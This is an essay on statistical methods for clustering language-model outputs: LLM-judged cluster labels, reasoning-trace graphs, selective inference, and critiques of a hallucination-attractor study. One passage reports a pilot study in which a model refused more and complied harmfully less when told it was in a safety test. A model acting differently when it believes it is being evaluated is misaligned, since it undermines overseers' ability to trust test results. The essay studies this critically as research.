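In the second, much more informative check, Goudarzi and colleagues gave two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the five solutions closest to the centre of each cluster. The models had to name a shared approach and count how many of the five solutions followed it. A cluster counted as coherent if at least four did and the approach was either more specific than the collection's topic label or cut across several topics. Generic labels such as "algebraic manipulation" were not accepted.

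The judges also assessed 80 control bundles in the same format, each made of five random solutions from other clusters of the same model and collection. A judge that finds a pattern in everything would approve many of these bundles too.

| Collection | Clusters | Mostly one topic | Coherent, Claude Opus 4.7 | Coherent, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43 | 100% | 91% | 88% |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 54 | 52% | 87% | 81% |
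| MathQA | 42 | 26% | 79% | 74% |
| NuminaMath | 46 | 2% | 76% | 72% |
| Hendrycks MATH | 40 | 0% | 78% | 70% |
| All clusters | 225 | 37% | 82% | 77% |
| Control bundles | 80 | – | 6% | 11% |

("Mostly one topic" means that more than 70 percent of the members share a topic label. GSM8K has only one topic, so all of its clusters qualify.)

One cluster from Hendrycks MATH contained problems from precalculus, geometry, algebra and number theory. Its five central solutions shared a method that a topic label would not have described. In each, the model turned the conditions into equations, eliminated variables and solved what was left.

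The low rates for the control bundles are good evidence that the judges weren't naming every bundle. But the comparison favours the real clusters, because it sets their five most central members against five solutions from anywhere else. A closer match would be a random solution and its four nearest neighbours, whichever clusters they belong to. If the judges found those bundles just as coherent, we could conclude that similar internal activity goes with similar approaches, but the boundaries between clusters would mean little. The central members also can't show whether a label fits the solutions near the edge of a cluster.

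The study's title contrasts approach with topic. Of the clusters based on written text, 82 percent were mostly about one topic, compared with 37 percent of those based on internal activity. However, Goudarzi and colleagues don't report asking the judges to look for shared approaches in the text clusters. The solutions in those clusters might also share approaches, so it is unclear how much the internal data add to what anyone could learn by reading the solutions.

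### When judge and generator are alike

Control bundles can reveal that a judge is too generous, but not that it responds to the wrong feature of the real clusters. Language models learn from overlapping data and write about mathematics in similar ways. If the solutions in a cluster all contain a phrase such as "let us set up an equation", a judge may recognise the phrase and name the approach that usually follows it, whatever the solutions actually do. Random bundles rarely share a phrase, so the judge would correctly reject them, and the gap between real clusters and controls would be large even if the labels were wrong.

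A second judge only helps if it makes different mistakes. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder tests, Claude Sonnet 3.5's feature scores correlated at 0.91 with those of another language model, QwQ 32B, and at 0.84 with people's. Part of this difference is noise, because people did only 10 to 20 trials per feature and the models did 100. Still, agreement between Claude and GPT is weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and a mathematician.

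Goudarzi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human labels and recommend that people check the examples. Rewriting all solutions in a uniform style before showing them to the judge would also help, so that they differ only in procedure. The judges in their study also saw a summary of each cluster's composition and information about neighbouring clusters. This could help a judge find a more specific label, but a test of what the solutions have in common would be cleaner without it.

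### Using the label on new outputs

If a label describes what the outputs in a cluster have in common, someone who knows only the label should be able to tell which new outputs belong in the cluster. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) bases a test on this idea. People read seven documents and 15 keywords from a group and wrote a label. They then rated how well seven other documents fitted the label, without knowing how strongly the clustering method had associated each one with the group.

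The researchers measured how much people agreed in these ratings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.80 for groups based on Wikipedia's own categories, which shows that people can do the task when the groups make sense. It was between 0.55 and 0.71 for groups that three topic models found in Wikipedia articles, and only between 0.31 and 0.37 for groups found in summaries of US bills. The usual automatic coherence score again did not predict the human results, with correlations between −0.18 and 0.01.

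The better language models in *ProxAnn* agreed with the human raters about as well as a randomly chosen person did. But a model can replace only one rater, and disagreement among several people is one of the clearest signs of a poor cluster.

The person or model that labels a cluster should not also test the label. In *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for features inside language models, the same model writes a description of a feature and then uses it to predict which texts activate that feature. A description could pass this test because the model interprets its own words in a way that other readers would not.

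Miller and Alexander (2025), in *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering*, chose the number of clusters by testing whether a model could match Twitter biographies to cluster names. Gemini Pro named each cluster, then used the full list of names to assign individual biographies. Its accuracy fell as the number of clusters rose, for both real and random clusters, partly because guessing gets harder with more options. They recommend 16 to 22 clusters, based on accuracy and a second measure that corrects for chance.

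However, when there were many clusters, random ones scored at least as high as real ones on the second measure. The name of a random group should contain almost no information about who belongs to it, so a chance-corrected score should stay near zero. Miller and Alexander suspect that a few extreme values raised the average. Until someone explains this result, it is hard to rely much on the recommended range.

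### Predicting how a trajectory ends

The tests so far measure whether readers can recognise a cluster. A cluster could pass all of them and still be unrelated to what the model does next. A more demanding test is whether the clusters predict an outcome that was not used to form them.

One research team tried this with models' written reasoning, sampling 1,000 traces for each of several puzzles, mostly from gpt-oss-20b. They split the traces into short steps and clustered steps that meant the same thing, such as "2 divides product: yes" and "So product divisible by 2". Each cluster became a point in a graph, and points were linked when their steps followed one another, so every trace was a path through the graph. The average trace had 316 tokens but 33 steps in the graph, and the graph took up 35 times less space than the original text.

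In an early version, the team merged any two steps that were similar enough. This joined long chains in which each step resembled the next but the first had almost nothing in common with the last. The geometry of embeddings allows this to happen quickly. If A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.75, and so do B and C, the similarity between A and C can be as low as

2 × 0.75² − 1 = 0.125

The team fixed this by merging two groups only if their least similar members had a similarity of at least 0.75. A language model then judged borderline cases, and the team accepted those merges only where the model approved at least about half of the possible pairs.

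To test the graph, they cut traces off at about 100 random points per puzzle and let the model continue 150 times from each. They then predicted the share of correct answers by averaging the results of the 20 complete traces whose paths best matched the unfinished one. When matching paths, they gave more weight to steps that usually led to the same outcome.

Across six test puzzles, the graph had the lowest average error, and Gemini 3 Pro did about as well when it could read 20 sample traces. Gemini without sample traces did considerably worse, as did three methods that compared embeddings of whole traces, sentences or steps without clustering them. But a constant guess of 50 percent also beat all four, so beating them shows little. The team says that none of the methods performed very well.

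The graph's advantage also depended on how certain the outcome was. The graph did well when the model was almost certain to end up right or almost certain to end up wrong. When the outcome was close to even, the methods without clusters did better, simply because they nearly always predicted between 30 and 50 percent.

The team did not compare against a better constant guess, the model's overall success rate on each puzzle, which can be calculated from the 1,000 traces. If the model solves a puzzle 80 percent of the time, always guessing 50 percent gives an average squared error 0.09 (0.3²) higher than always guessing 80 percent. The unfinished traces also came from the same 1,000 used to build the graph, so a trace's 20 matches could include its own complete version.

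Six puzzles are a small sample, however many traces each one has. A method that is no better than its rival would still win on at least five of six puzzles about 11 percent of the time. The team sensibly tuned its method on a separate competition problem, but two of the methods without clusters reused the matching procedure tuned for the graph, so better versions of those two may exist. The result is a reason to try the graph on many more prompts, with every method tuned separately, but it doesn't establish that such graphs predict reasoning in general.

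The team also built a coarser graph of whole strategies. A language model read about 100 traces and listed the strategies with typical keywords, and the software then searched all 1,000 traces for those keywords. To check the method, the team wrote prompts with a known structure, so they knew in advance what the graph should show. One prompt told the model to choose between two explanations for a software bug, each with its own follow-up steps. The graph showed the expected fork, although real prompts may be much less tidy.

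### Changing the trajectory

A cluster of steps can predict the outcome without affecting it. For example, "let me check that again" might appear more often in traces that end in a wrong answer because the model writes it when a problem is hard. To find out whether the step matters, a researcher has to remove or replace it and let the model continue many times, as in Macar and colleagues' blackmail experiment. Replacing it with another step from the same cluster serves as a control, since that should change the outcome little if the label captures what matters.

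Goudarzi and colleagues tested whether the clusters reflect approaches by changing the prompt. They took 50 problems and wrote two paraphrases of each, as well as prompts that asked for different valid approaches, 130 in total. If the clusters do reflect approaches, responses to the paraphrases should stay in the original cluster, and responses to requests for different approaches should fall into different ones. They required at least 70 percent of paraphrases to stay, and at least half of the problems to have responses in two or more clusters when the requested approach varied. Seven of the eight models met both criteria.

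These two rates are hard to compare because a problem with several approach prompts has several chances to land in a second cluster. If three approach prompts behaved just like independent paraphrases, of which a share q stays in the original cluster, up to 1 − q³ of the problems would still land in more than one cluster. The table's last column gives this figure.

| Model | Paraphrases that stayed | Problems with more than one cluster | Expected if approach made no difference |
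|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The effect is large for Ministral 8B and may be absent for the smallest Qwen model. The last column is somewhat too high, because there were only 2.6 approach prompts per problem on average and results for paraphrases of the same problem are probably correlated. Overall, the requested approach seems to influence the cluster, but less than the first two columns suggest.

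The experiment also doesn't test a prediction that follows from the label. If a cluster stands for "try every case", requests to try every case should lead to that cluster for many different problems. The published rate only measures how often different requests for the same problem led to different clusters, which could happen even if no cluster stood for a particular approach. And because the intervention changes the prompt, it can't show which internal components carry out an approach, as Goudarzi and colleagues acknowledge.

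### Real kinds or useful summaries

Researchers disagree about what a good cluster is, and this affects which of these tests matter. Some hold that it is a real category in the model's behaviour, there whether or not anyone looks for it, so different reasonable methods should find it. Others hold that it is a useful summary for a stated purpose, so several groupings of the same outputs can be equally good.

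Goudarzi and colleagues describe their clusters in two ways. Their title describes how reasoning "is organized", which is a claim about real kinds, but in their limitations they call the clusters descriptive and "not a unique taxonomy". The evidence better supports the description in the limitations.

A claim that clusters are real kinds needs to pass several hard tests. The clusters should reappear with new prompts and other measures of similarity, and the data should have gaps that don't appear in artificial data generated without groups. Each label should fit members at the edge of its cluster as well as those at the centre, and fit near neighbours in other clusters much less often. The clusters should also predict something that wasn't used to form them, and respond to interventions in the way their labels imply. Blind labels and intruder tests are useful early checks, but clusters that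 only divide up a continuous range can pass both.

Clusters can be a useful summary even if there are no gaps between them and no single correct number of them. Prouteau and colleagues suggest using few topics for an overview of a field and many for finding one specific theory. The main tests are whether the intended readers can apply the labels to new outputs, and whether the clusters help with the task more than a simpler alternative does. Hoyle and colleagues argue in both of their studies that evaluations should be based on what users need, because people always analyse documents in a particular field and for a particular reason.

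A cluster can be a real group and easy to name without being useful. Miller and Alexander give the example of a cluster of tweets in which a bot repeats "Check the weather app", which is little use to someone who wants to know how people talk about the weather.

In the mathematics study, Goudarzi and colleagues suggest that developers could balance training data by approach instead of topic, which is a claim about the clusters' usefulness. To test it, developers could train one model on data balanced by cluster and another on the same amount of data balanced by topic, then compare them on new problems. If the first model did better, the clusters would be useful for balancing training data, even if another method would have drawn different boundaries.

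## When clusters can support a hypothesis test

Researchers who sort a model's outputs into clusters often then test whether the clusters differ. They might report that the answers in one cluster are significantly longer than those in another, with p below 0.001. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis is true, which here means that the clusters don't really differ. Researchers usually call values below 0.05 significant. But the standard tests assume that someone fixed the groups before looking at the data, and a clustering method may have grouped the long answers together because they were long.

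### Clusters that differ by construction

Suppose the lengths of a model's outputs follow a single bell curve, so there is only one kind of output. If a researcher splits 200 of them at the average, the two halves differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, while lengths within each half vary by only 0.6. In a t-test, the usual test for comparing two averages, that gap is almost 19 standard errors. Even with twenty outputs, it would be about six standard errors, with a p-value near 0.00001. *Post-clustering difference testing* (Hivert, Agniel and colleagues, 2022) repeated a version of this 2,000 times, using a clustering method to choose the split, and got p-values that were consistently too small.

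Double use of data is the mistake of choosing a hypothesis from a data set and then testing it on the same data as if it had been fixed beforehand. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2022) demonstrate the problem with 2,000 simulated data sets, each containing 100 points with two features, all drawn from the same normal distribution. They used hierarchical clustering to divide each data set into three clusters and tested whether two of these, picked at random, had different means. Because all the points had the same true mean, a valid test would give a p-value below 0.05 in only 5 percent of data sets. The standard test gave one far more often.

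The error is largest when the data have no real groups. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, calculated ordinary 90 percent confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters. The intervals contained the true difference 91 percent of the time when the data had strong groups, but only 37 percent when the data had none. When the groups are obvious, the method finds nearly the same ones every time, so using the same data to choose and compare them hardly matters. But groups that obvious, such as answers of "Canberra" and answers of "Sydney", can be told apart without a test.

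Using the same data to form clusters and to test them can also mislead a researcher who describes clusters by the features that differ between them. In *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*, Chen and Gao (2023) simulated data from two groups that differed in two of ten correlated features. After k-means split the data into two clusters, a standard test also found differences in features that did not differ between the original groups. A researcher who used such tests to name clusters of outputs could list many traits, several of which differ only because of the clustering.

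### Why splitting the sample does not help

Clustering half of the outputs and running the test on the other half can show whether the same clusters appear again, but it doesn't make the test valid. The researcher still has to assign each output in the second half to a cluster before testing. If the rule from the first half is that outputs above 50 sentences are "long", the long outputs in the second half will be longer than the others because the rule selected them for their length. The same would happen with a boundary from an unrelated study.

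Gao and colleagues confirmed this by clustering half of their points and assigning each remaining point to a cluster by its three nearest neighbours in the first half. The standard test on the second half still found false differences far too often. Chen and Witten (2022) got the same result with k-means in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*.

A valid test needs two independent measurements of each item, one to assign it to a cluster and another to compare the clusters. Statisticians can sometimes create both from a single measurement by a technique called thinning. If a measurement x has bell-shaped noise with a known variance, they draw a random number w from the same distribution as the noise, then use x + w for clustering and x − w for testing. The two results are independent and have the same mean as x. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) cautions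 that such methods depend on having the right model of the noise.

With language models, the second measurement is often available without added noise. Suppose the researcher has ten runs of each prompt and wants to cluster the prompts by answer length. They can cluster the prompts using the first five runs and compare the clusters using the other five. If the clusters only reflected luck, the difference in length between them should disappear in the second five runs. This works for clusters of prompts but not for clusters of single outputs, since nobody can sample the same output twice.

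### A p-value that allows for the clustering

Selective inference keeps the original data and changes what the observed difference is compared with. The standard test compares it with all the differences that chance could produce. Gao and colleagues compare it only with those from data sets in which the method would have returned the same two clusters. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the distance d between the centres of the two clusters.
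2. Keep everything else fixed, including the other clusters and the position of each point relative to its own centre.
3. Slide the two clusters together or apart along the line between their centres, and record the set S of distances at which the method still returns the same two clusters.
4. Calculate how likely a distance of at least d would be under the null hypothesis, counting only distances in S.

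If D is the distance that chance would produce, the p-value is

p = P(D ≥ d and D is in S) / P(D is in S)

If q independent features have the same known standard deviation σ, and the clusters contain n₁ and n₂ items, D has the same distribution as cL. Here c = σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), and L is the length of a vector of q independent standard normal numbers. With two features, P(D ≥ d) = exp(−d² / (2c²)).

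Suppose two clusters of 50 outputs each have centres 1.6 apart and σ is 1, so c is 0.2. The table shows how the p-value depends on how close together the clusters could have been.

| The same clusters come back at distances above | p-value |
|---|---|
| 0 (the standard test) | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1.0 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1.5 | 0.02 |
| 1.55 | 0.14 |

In the last row, the method would have merged or redrawn the clusters if they had been slightly closer. Any data set that produced these clusters would therefore have a distance of at least 1.55 between them, so a distance of 1.6 is unremarkable.

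Gao and colleagues also tried the method on real data, clustering 600 immune cells of a single type into three groups. The standard test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of groups, while their test gave 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When they mixed three types of cell, their test gave p-values that were all below 10⁻²⁷, so it can detect real groups.

The new test can also miss real differences between clusters. In data on the bills and flippers of 107 penguins, it correctly found no significant difference between two clusters of the same species (p = 0.59, compared with 0.004 from the standard test). But it gave p-values of 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71 for three pairs of clusters from different species that looked far apart on the plot. The observed distances were close to the lower edge of S, where the test has little power. A large selective p-value is therefore poor evidence that two clusters are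 the same.

### The extension to k-means

K-means is harder because many sequences of intermediate groupings can lead to the same final clusters. Finding every distance that gives those clusters could mean checking an enormous number of sequences. Chen and Witten avoid this by counting only data sets in which every item has the same assignment at every step as it had in the original data. Whether an item is closer to one centre than another then depends on a quadratic inequality in the distance, so they can solve for S exactly. The test remains valid, but the extra restriction reduces its power.

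Their test covers a single start of k-means with a fixed number of clusters, k. Researchers often run k-means from many starts, compare several values of k and then test the pair of clusters that looks most interesting. These choices also depend on the data. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* lists the choice of feature, cluster pair and number of groups among the decisions that can invalidate a later test.

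Statisticians have started to account for these choices. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025) compares forecasts using tests that allow for both multiple starts and the choice of k. Yun and He's *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) tests many pairs at once and handles some cases in which the data determined which pair to test. For hierarchical clustering, *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) adds a little randomness to the merging, which gives a valid p-value at each merge and more power than earlier methods.

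### Assumptions that embeddings may break

All of this depends on a model of the data. Gao and colleagues and Chen and Witten assume that the items are independent, that each is a true mean plus bell-shaped noise, and that the researcher knows the size of the noise. In practice the researcher has to estimate it, and clustering makes that difficult. Variation within clusters underestimates the noise because k-means minimises that variation, while variation across the whole sample overestimates it if there are real groups.

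Chen and Gao (2026) measured both errors in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*. Standard tests that ignored the clustering rejected a true null hypothesis in 85 to 100 percent of their simulations. Chen and Witten's test rejected a true null hypothesis 16.1 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent, when it used the within-cluster estimate of the noise. With the whole-sample estimate, the test detected 18 percent of real differences in a setting where it would have detected 78 percent with the true noise.

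Their new test needs no estimate. It separates the data for the two clusters into a part that depends on the size and correlation of the noise, and a part whose distribution is the same whatever the noise is. It holds the first part fixed, rotates the second at random and keeps the rotations that reproduce the two clusters. The test rejected a true null hypothesis 5.7 percent of the time and detected 99 percent of real differences in the same setting.

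The new test requires the two clusters together to contain at least two more items than there are dimensions. Hidden states with 1,536 numbers would therefore require at least 1,538 outputs across the two clusters. Principal component analysis could reduce the dimensions, but it uses all the outputs to find its directions, so the shortened vectors are no longer independent. Repeated runs of the same prompt also break the independence assumption. Many researchers scale embeddings to length 1, which puts them on the surface of a sphere, where they can't have a bell-shaped distribution in every direction.

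Some newer methods relax individual assumptions. *Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization* (2026) gives a test for clusters of count data with many zeros, which can include word counts. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) extends selective inference to k-means on features extracted by a neural network. Its worked example uses a piecewise-linear network, which makes it possible to track how the features change as the input moves along a line. Language models process text in a more complicated way, and text isn't numerical data with normally distributed noise, so for now a selective p-value for clusters of text embeddings is at best approximate.

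Even a perfect test like this would not show that outputs fall into separate kinds. If true means are spread evenly along a range, the upper and lower halves still have different average means, so a test with enough data should reject the null hypothesis.

### Freezing the rule and comparing conditions

Most questions about language models don't require a test of whether clusters differ from each other. Researchers more often want to know whether changing the prompt makes one kind of answer more common. A much simpler valid design can test this, and it uses the clusters only as categories.

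Suppose a pilot study produced a cluster of "cautious answers", and the researcher wants to know whether the model gives more of them when the prompt says the user is a doctor. The researcher first freezes the grouping rule. For k-means, this means saving the embedding model and the cluster centres. If a language model does the sorting, it means keeping the same model, instructions and category definitions. The researcher also writes down which category they will compare. They then collect fresh outputs for new prompts, with and without the line about the doctor, and apply the rule without knowing which condition each output came from.

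If the line makes no difference, both conditions have the same distribution of outputs, and any fixed rule will put the same share of each into the category on average. The test is therefore valid even if the clusters are arbitrary divisions of a continuous range. A bad rule might miss a real effect or make it hard to interpret, but it can create a false one only if it responds to the condition directly, for example because a judge is shown the sentence about the doctor.

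For a claim about prompts in general, the prompt is the unit of analysis. The researcher calculates the share of cautious answers for each prompt in both conditions and takes the difference, which gives one number per prompt however many runs there are. Treating the runs as independent would ignore the design effect. To get a p-value, the researcher can use a permutation test, which recalculates the result after rearranging the data in ways that would be equally likely under the null hypothesis. Here that means swapping the two conditions within randomly chosen prompts. With N prompts there are 2ᴺ patterns of swaps, so if the share rises for every prompt, the two-sided p-value is

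p = 2 / 2ᴺ

The smallest p-value this test can give is 0.031 with six prompts and 0.0625 with five, so with five prompts it can't reach significance at the 0.05 level, even with thousands of runs. Shuffling individual runs within each prompt could produce a much smaller p-value, but it would support a claim only about those five prompts.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, used a similar design with categories they had defined themselves. They gave each model 20 requests, each framed in three ways: as part of a safety test, as a message from a live user and as a neutral request. Each framing had two paraphrases, and the model answered each version seven times, giving 840 answers per model. A language model sorted the answers into refusals, harmful compliance and two other categories, without seeing how the request had been framed.

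OLMo-3-7B-Instruct refused 59.3 percent of the time when told it was in a safety test and 47.5 percent under the neutral framing. Burnat and Davidson tested this difference across the 20 requests and got p = 0.007. Harmful compliance was 3.6 percent in the safety test and 7.1 percent with a live user, with p = 0.024. But the rate differed for only six requests, all lower in the safety test, and an exact two-sided test on six changes can't give a p-value below 0.031. The published value must therefore come from an approximation that gives a slightly low p-value when there are so few changes.

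A single request accounted for 29 of the 48 harmful answers across the three framings, so treating the 840 answers as independent would have given that request far too much weight. The conclusions also depended on the sorting rule. When another safety classifier sorted the same answers, harmful compliance still fell, but most of the differences between model families were no longer significant. Burnat and Davidson describe the work as a pilot and plan a confirmatory study with 480 requests.

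### Testing an outcome from outside the clustering

A researcher with no conditions to compare may want to test whether the clusters predict an outcome, such as which prompts lead to wrong answers. This test can use the original data if nobody used the outcome to form the clusters or to choose the features, the model layer or the number of clusters k. Under the null hypothesis, the outcome is unrelated to the features, and so also to any clusters made from them.

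A common measure of how well clusters predict a rate is the share of the variance between prompts that lies between clusters:

η² = Σₖ nₖ(r̄ₖ − r̄)² / Σᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)²

Here rᵢ is the rate of wrong answers for prompt i, r̄ₖ is the average rate in cluster k, nₖ is the number of prompts in that cluster, and r̄ is the overall average. The permutation test shuffles the rates among the prompts thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled data give an η² at least as high as the observed value.

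The result is easy to misread when the prompts come from different categories. Suppose ten prompts ask for capitals and have a 60 percent error rate, ten ask for sums and have a 10 percent error rate, and a clustering method puts each category in its own cluster. Shuffling the error rates among all twenty prompts gives a tiny p-value, but only because one category is harder, which the researcher could see without clustering.

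Shuffling rates only among prompts of the same category fixes this problem. In the example, every such shuffle leaves the clusters' average rates unchanged, so the p-value is 1. The clusters contain no information about errors beyond what the category provides. If the method had divided the capitals into two clusters with different error rates, shuffling within categories could detect the difference.

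Researchers who try several layers or numbers of clusters and keep the best result also have to allow for multiple comparisons. If the null hypothesis is true in all of 28 independent tests, the chance that at least one gives p below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76 percent. The Bonferroni correction is the simplest remedy. It multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, but is often too strict when the tests are related, as they are for neighbouring layers. Repeating the whole search for every shuffle is more precise. A researcher who tried 28 layers with five values of k would compute all 140 values of η² again for each shuffle, then compare the best real value with the best value from each shuffle.

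Even after a correction, the winner still tends to look better than it is. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a contest with one truly superior candidate and calculated 90 percent intervals for whichever candidate came first. With a Bonferroni correction, the intervals contained the winner's true value 98 percent of the time overall, but only 81 percent of the time when the wrong candidate had won by chance. In those cases, uncorrected intervals never contained the true value.

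### Five clusters of hallucinations

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, published in April 2026, Gokturk Aytug Akarlar uses clusters of this kind to make the ambitious claim that a model's hidden state selects one of a few "regimes" before the model writes its first token. Akarlar also argues that hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs, behave like attractors that are easy to enter and hard to leave.

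The study used one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is tiny by current standards at 1.5 billion parameters. Akarlar wrote 61 prompts in six categories and sampled 20 answers to each at temperature 0.7. Software classified each answer as correct, hallucinated or other by searching it for expected phrases. Akarlar then took the layer 15 hidden state at the end of each prompt, reduced these states to 20 dimensions and grouped them into five clusters with k-means.

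| Cluster label | Prompts | Hallucination rate | Categories of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 6 | 7% | 6 factual |
| Computation | 4 | 9% | 4 arithmetic |
| Reasoning | 15 | 30% | 8 factual, 4 multi-step, 2 fictitious, 1 leading |
| Saddle | 13 | 46% | 13 false-premise |
| Narrative | 23 | 83% | 20 fictitious, 2 leading, 1 false-premise |

(False-premise prompts contain an error, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe". Fictitious prompts ask about invented people, places and theories. Leading prompts mention a common misconception.)

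The published η² is 0.55, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁹. But the hallucination rate influenced the choice of clusters. The clustering used layer 15, which predicted that rate best of 28 layers, and five clusters, the number that gave the highest η². The silhouette score, which doesn't depend on the hallucination rate, was higher with six clusters (0.312) than with five (0.264). The p-value is too small because its calculation doesn't account for either choice.

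The choice of layer probably didn't create the overall relationship. Predictions from the hidden state correlated with the hallucination rate at 0.776 in layer 15 and above 0.6 in every layer. None of 1,000 random shuffles of the rates produced a correlation as strong as the one in layer 15. Even multiplied by 28 to correct for the choice of layer, the p-value would be about 0.03. The more serious problem is that the shuffles moved rates between categories.

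Akarlar designed the categories to provoke hallucinations in different ways, so they should predict hallucination rates well. In the published results for each prompt, the six categories alone account for 75 percent of the variance in these rates, while the five clusters account for about 57 percent. (The published figure for the clusters is 0.55, slightly lower than the value implied by the study's own test statistic.) A prompt's category therefore predicts its hallucination rate better than its cluster does.

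Akarlar checked for this by repeating the predictions within the three largest categories. The correlations were −0.05 for the 22 fictitious prompts, −0.20 for the 14 false-premise prompts and 0.45 for the 14 factual ones, and none was significant. Combining the factual and false-premise prompts gave a correlation of 0.43 (p = 0.022), which Akarlar interprets as a signal that remains after partly controlling for category. But the average rate is 23 percent in one of these two categories and 50 percent in the other, and category alone gives a correlation of about 0.47.

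Despite these results, the hidden state may still contain information within a category. With 14 prompts, a test would detect a true correlation of 0.5 less than half the time. Nearly all the fictitious prompts also have high hallucination rates, which leaves little variation to predict, and almost a third of that variation is noise from having only 20 runs.

The label "retrieval" can mislead. The cluster appears to consist of six prompts that all begin with phrases like "The 23rd President of the United States", because the results for those prompts match the cluster's published average and spread. Of the 120 answers to these prompts, the software classified two as correct, nine as hallucinated and 109 as neither. The hallucination rate of 7 percent therefore doesn't show that the model recalls these facts reliably.

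The factual prompts are also the only category that the clusters divide into two sizeable groups. If the six prompts about presidents do form one group, its average hallucination rate is 7.5 percent, compared with 34 percent for the other eight prompts. Of the 3,003 ways to divide the 14 prompts into groups of six and eight, about 6 percent give a difference at least this large. Even this result overstates the evidence for a difference, because the test treats six versions of one sentence as six independent prompts.

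### Counting the prompts that go both ways

Akarlar calls a prompt "bifurcating" if at least two of its 20 answers are correct and at least two are hallucinated. Of the 61 prompts, 27 are bifurcating according to both the main text and the table of results by category, but the table's rows (13 false-premise, 8 fictitious, 4 factual, 2 arithmetic and 1 leading) add up to 28. In the table of individual prompts, only 12 false-premise prompts meet the definition. A prompt about the Great Wall of China doesn't meet it because it had eight correct answers but only one hallucination, and a prompt about Shakespeare doesn't because it had no correct answers. So the total of 27 is right, and the table by category should list 12 false-premise prompts instead of 13.

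This affects one of the study's main findings, that the "saddle" cluster contains 12 of the 13 bifurcating false-premise prompts. By the corrected count, it contains all 12. But the cluster consists of 13 of the 14 false-premise prompts, and any 13 of them would include at least 11 of the 12 bifurcating ones. The result therefore follows almost automatically from the clusters' match with the categories, and doesn't show that the model represents uncertain prompts in a special way.

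The count also depends on the number of runs. A prompt that usually gets correct answers but gets hallucinations 5 percent of the time would have only about a 26 percent chance of producing at least two in 20 runs. With several hundred runs, it would almost certainly count as bifurcating. Akarlar acknowledges that bifurcation is a matter of degree.

### Replacing hidden states

The claim about attractors rests on a separate experiment with activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another and then lets the model continue. Akarlar put states from correct runs into hallucinating runs of the same prompt to see whether the answers became correct, and did the reverse. The experiment covered 28 layers, with three trials on each of eight prompts, or 24 trials for each layer and direction.

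Layer 24 was the best layer for correcting hallucinations, with 8 of 24 trials (33.3 percent) becoming correct, but there is no good evidence that it is special. When Akarlar simply reran the prompts, 5 of 48 answers (10.4 percent) were correct. The difference has a p-value of 0.025, which a Bonferroni correction for searching 28 layers would raise to 0.7. The average correction rate over all layers was 16 percent. If every layer had that true rate and the layers were independent, the best of the 28 would still reach at least 8 out of 24 about 55 percent of the time.

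The p-value also depends on the 24 trials being independent, but they come from only eight prompts. If two or three prompts were easy to correct, most of the successes could have come from them. A test with the prompt as the unit would use eight differences, one per prompt.

Layer 20 shows how much a top result can shrink when the experiment is repeated. It had the highest rate of turning correct runs into hallucinations, at 87.5 percent. In two later repeats of the intervention, the rate was about 58 to 67 percent, close to the 68.5 percent average for all layers. Its correction rate was 20.8 percent at first, then 29.2 and 12.5 percent. Each layer 20 rate comes from 24 trials, so a difference of four trials changes it by 17 percentage points.

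The lowest rate of turning correct runs into hallucinations, 54.2 percent, was higher than the best correction rate, so the contrast between the two directions doesn't depend on which layer is picked. Akarlar takes this asymmetry as evidence that hallucinations are stable states that capture the model. But about 90 percent of ordinary reruns of these prompts were also not correct, so any disturbance that made the model return to its usual answer would spoil most correct runs and repair few wrong ones. Ruling this out would require replacing states in correct runs with states from other correct runs. Akarlar ran the equivalent control for hallucinating runs but reports none for correct ones.

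### What remains of the hallucination study

Akarlar lists many of these problems as limitations, including the single model, the wide margins of error, the uncorrected search over 28 layers and the crude matching of phrases. Akarlar says that the results for the best layers are exploratory and that a confirmatory study should use at least 100 trials per condition, with the layers fixed in advance. Akarlar also writes that the clusters overlap and that "regime" describes a pattern in the risk of hallucination, without implying fully separate internal states. The abstract is worded much less cautiously and presents the attractor account as a finding.

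The study gives good evidence that this model can answer the same prompt both correctly and incorrectly, across several types of prompt. It also shows that the hidden state before the first token differs between the categories, and that this difference is enough to predict which prompts in the collection are risky. The correlation is already 0.62 in the first layer, which suggests that much of the signal comes from the wording of the prompts. These findings are useful starting points for a confirmatory study, but explaining them doesn't require five regimes or attractors.

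Such a study could keep the layer and the five cluster centres fixed and apply them to new prompts. Each category would need many differently worded prompts, with enough of them falling into different clusters. Detecting a correlation within a category 80 percent of the time takes about 29 prompts if the correlation is 0.5 and about 85 if it is 0.3. For the patching experiment, 100 prompts with one trial each would be far more informative than another 100 trials on the same eight prompts.
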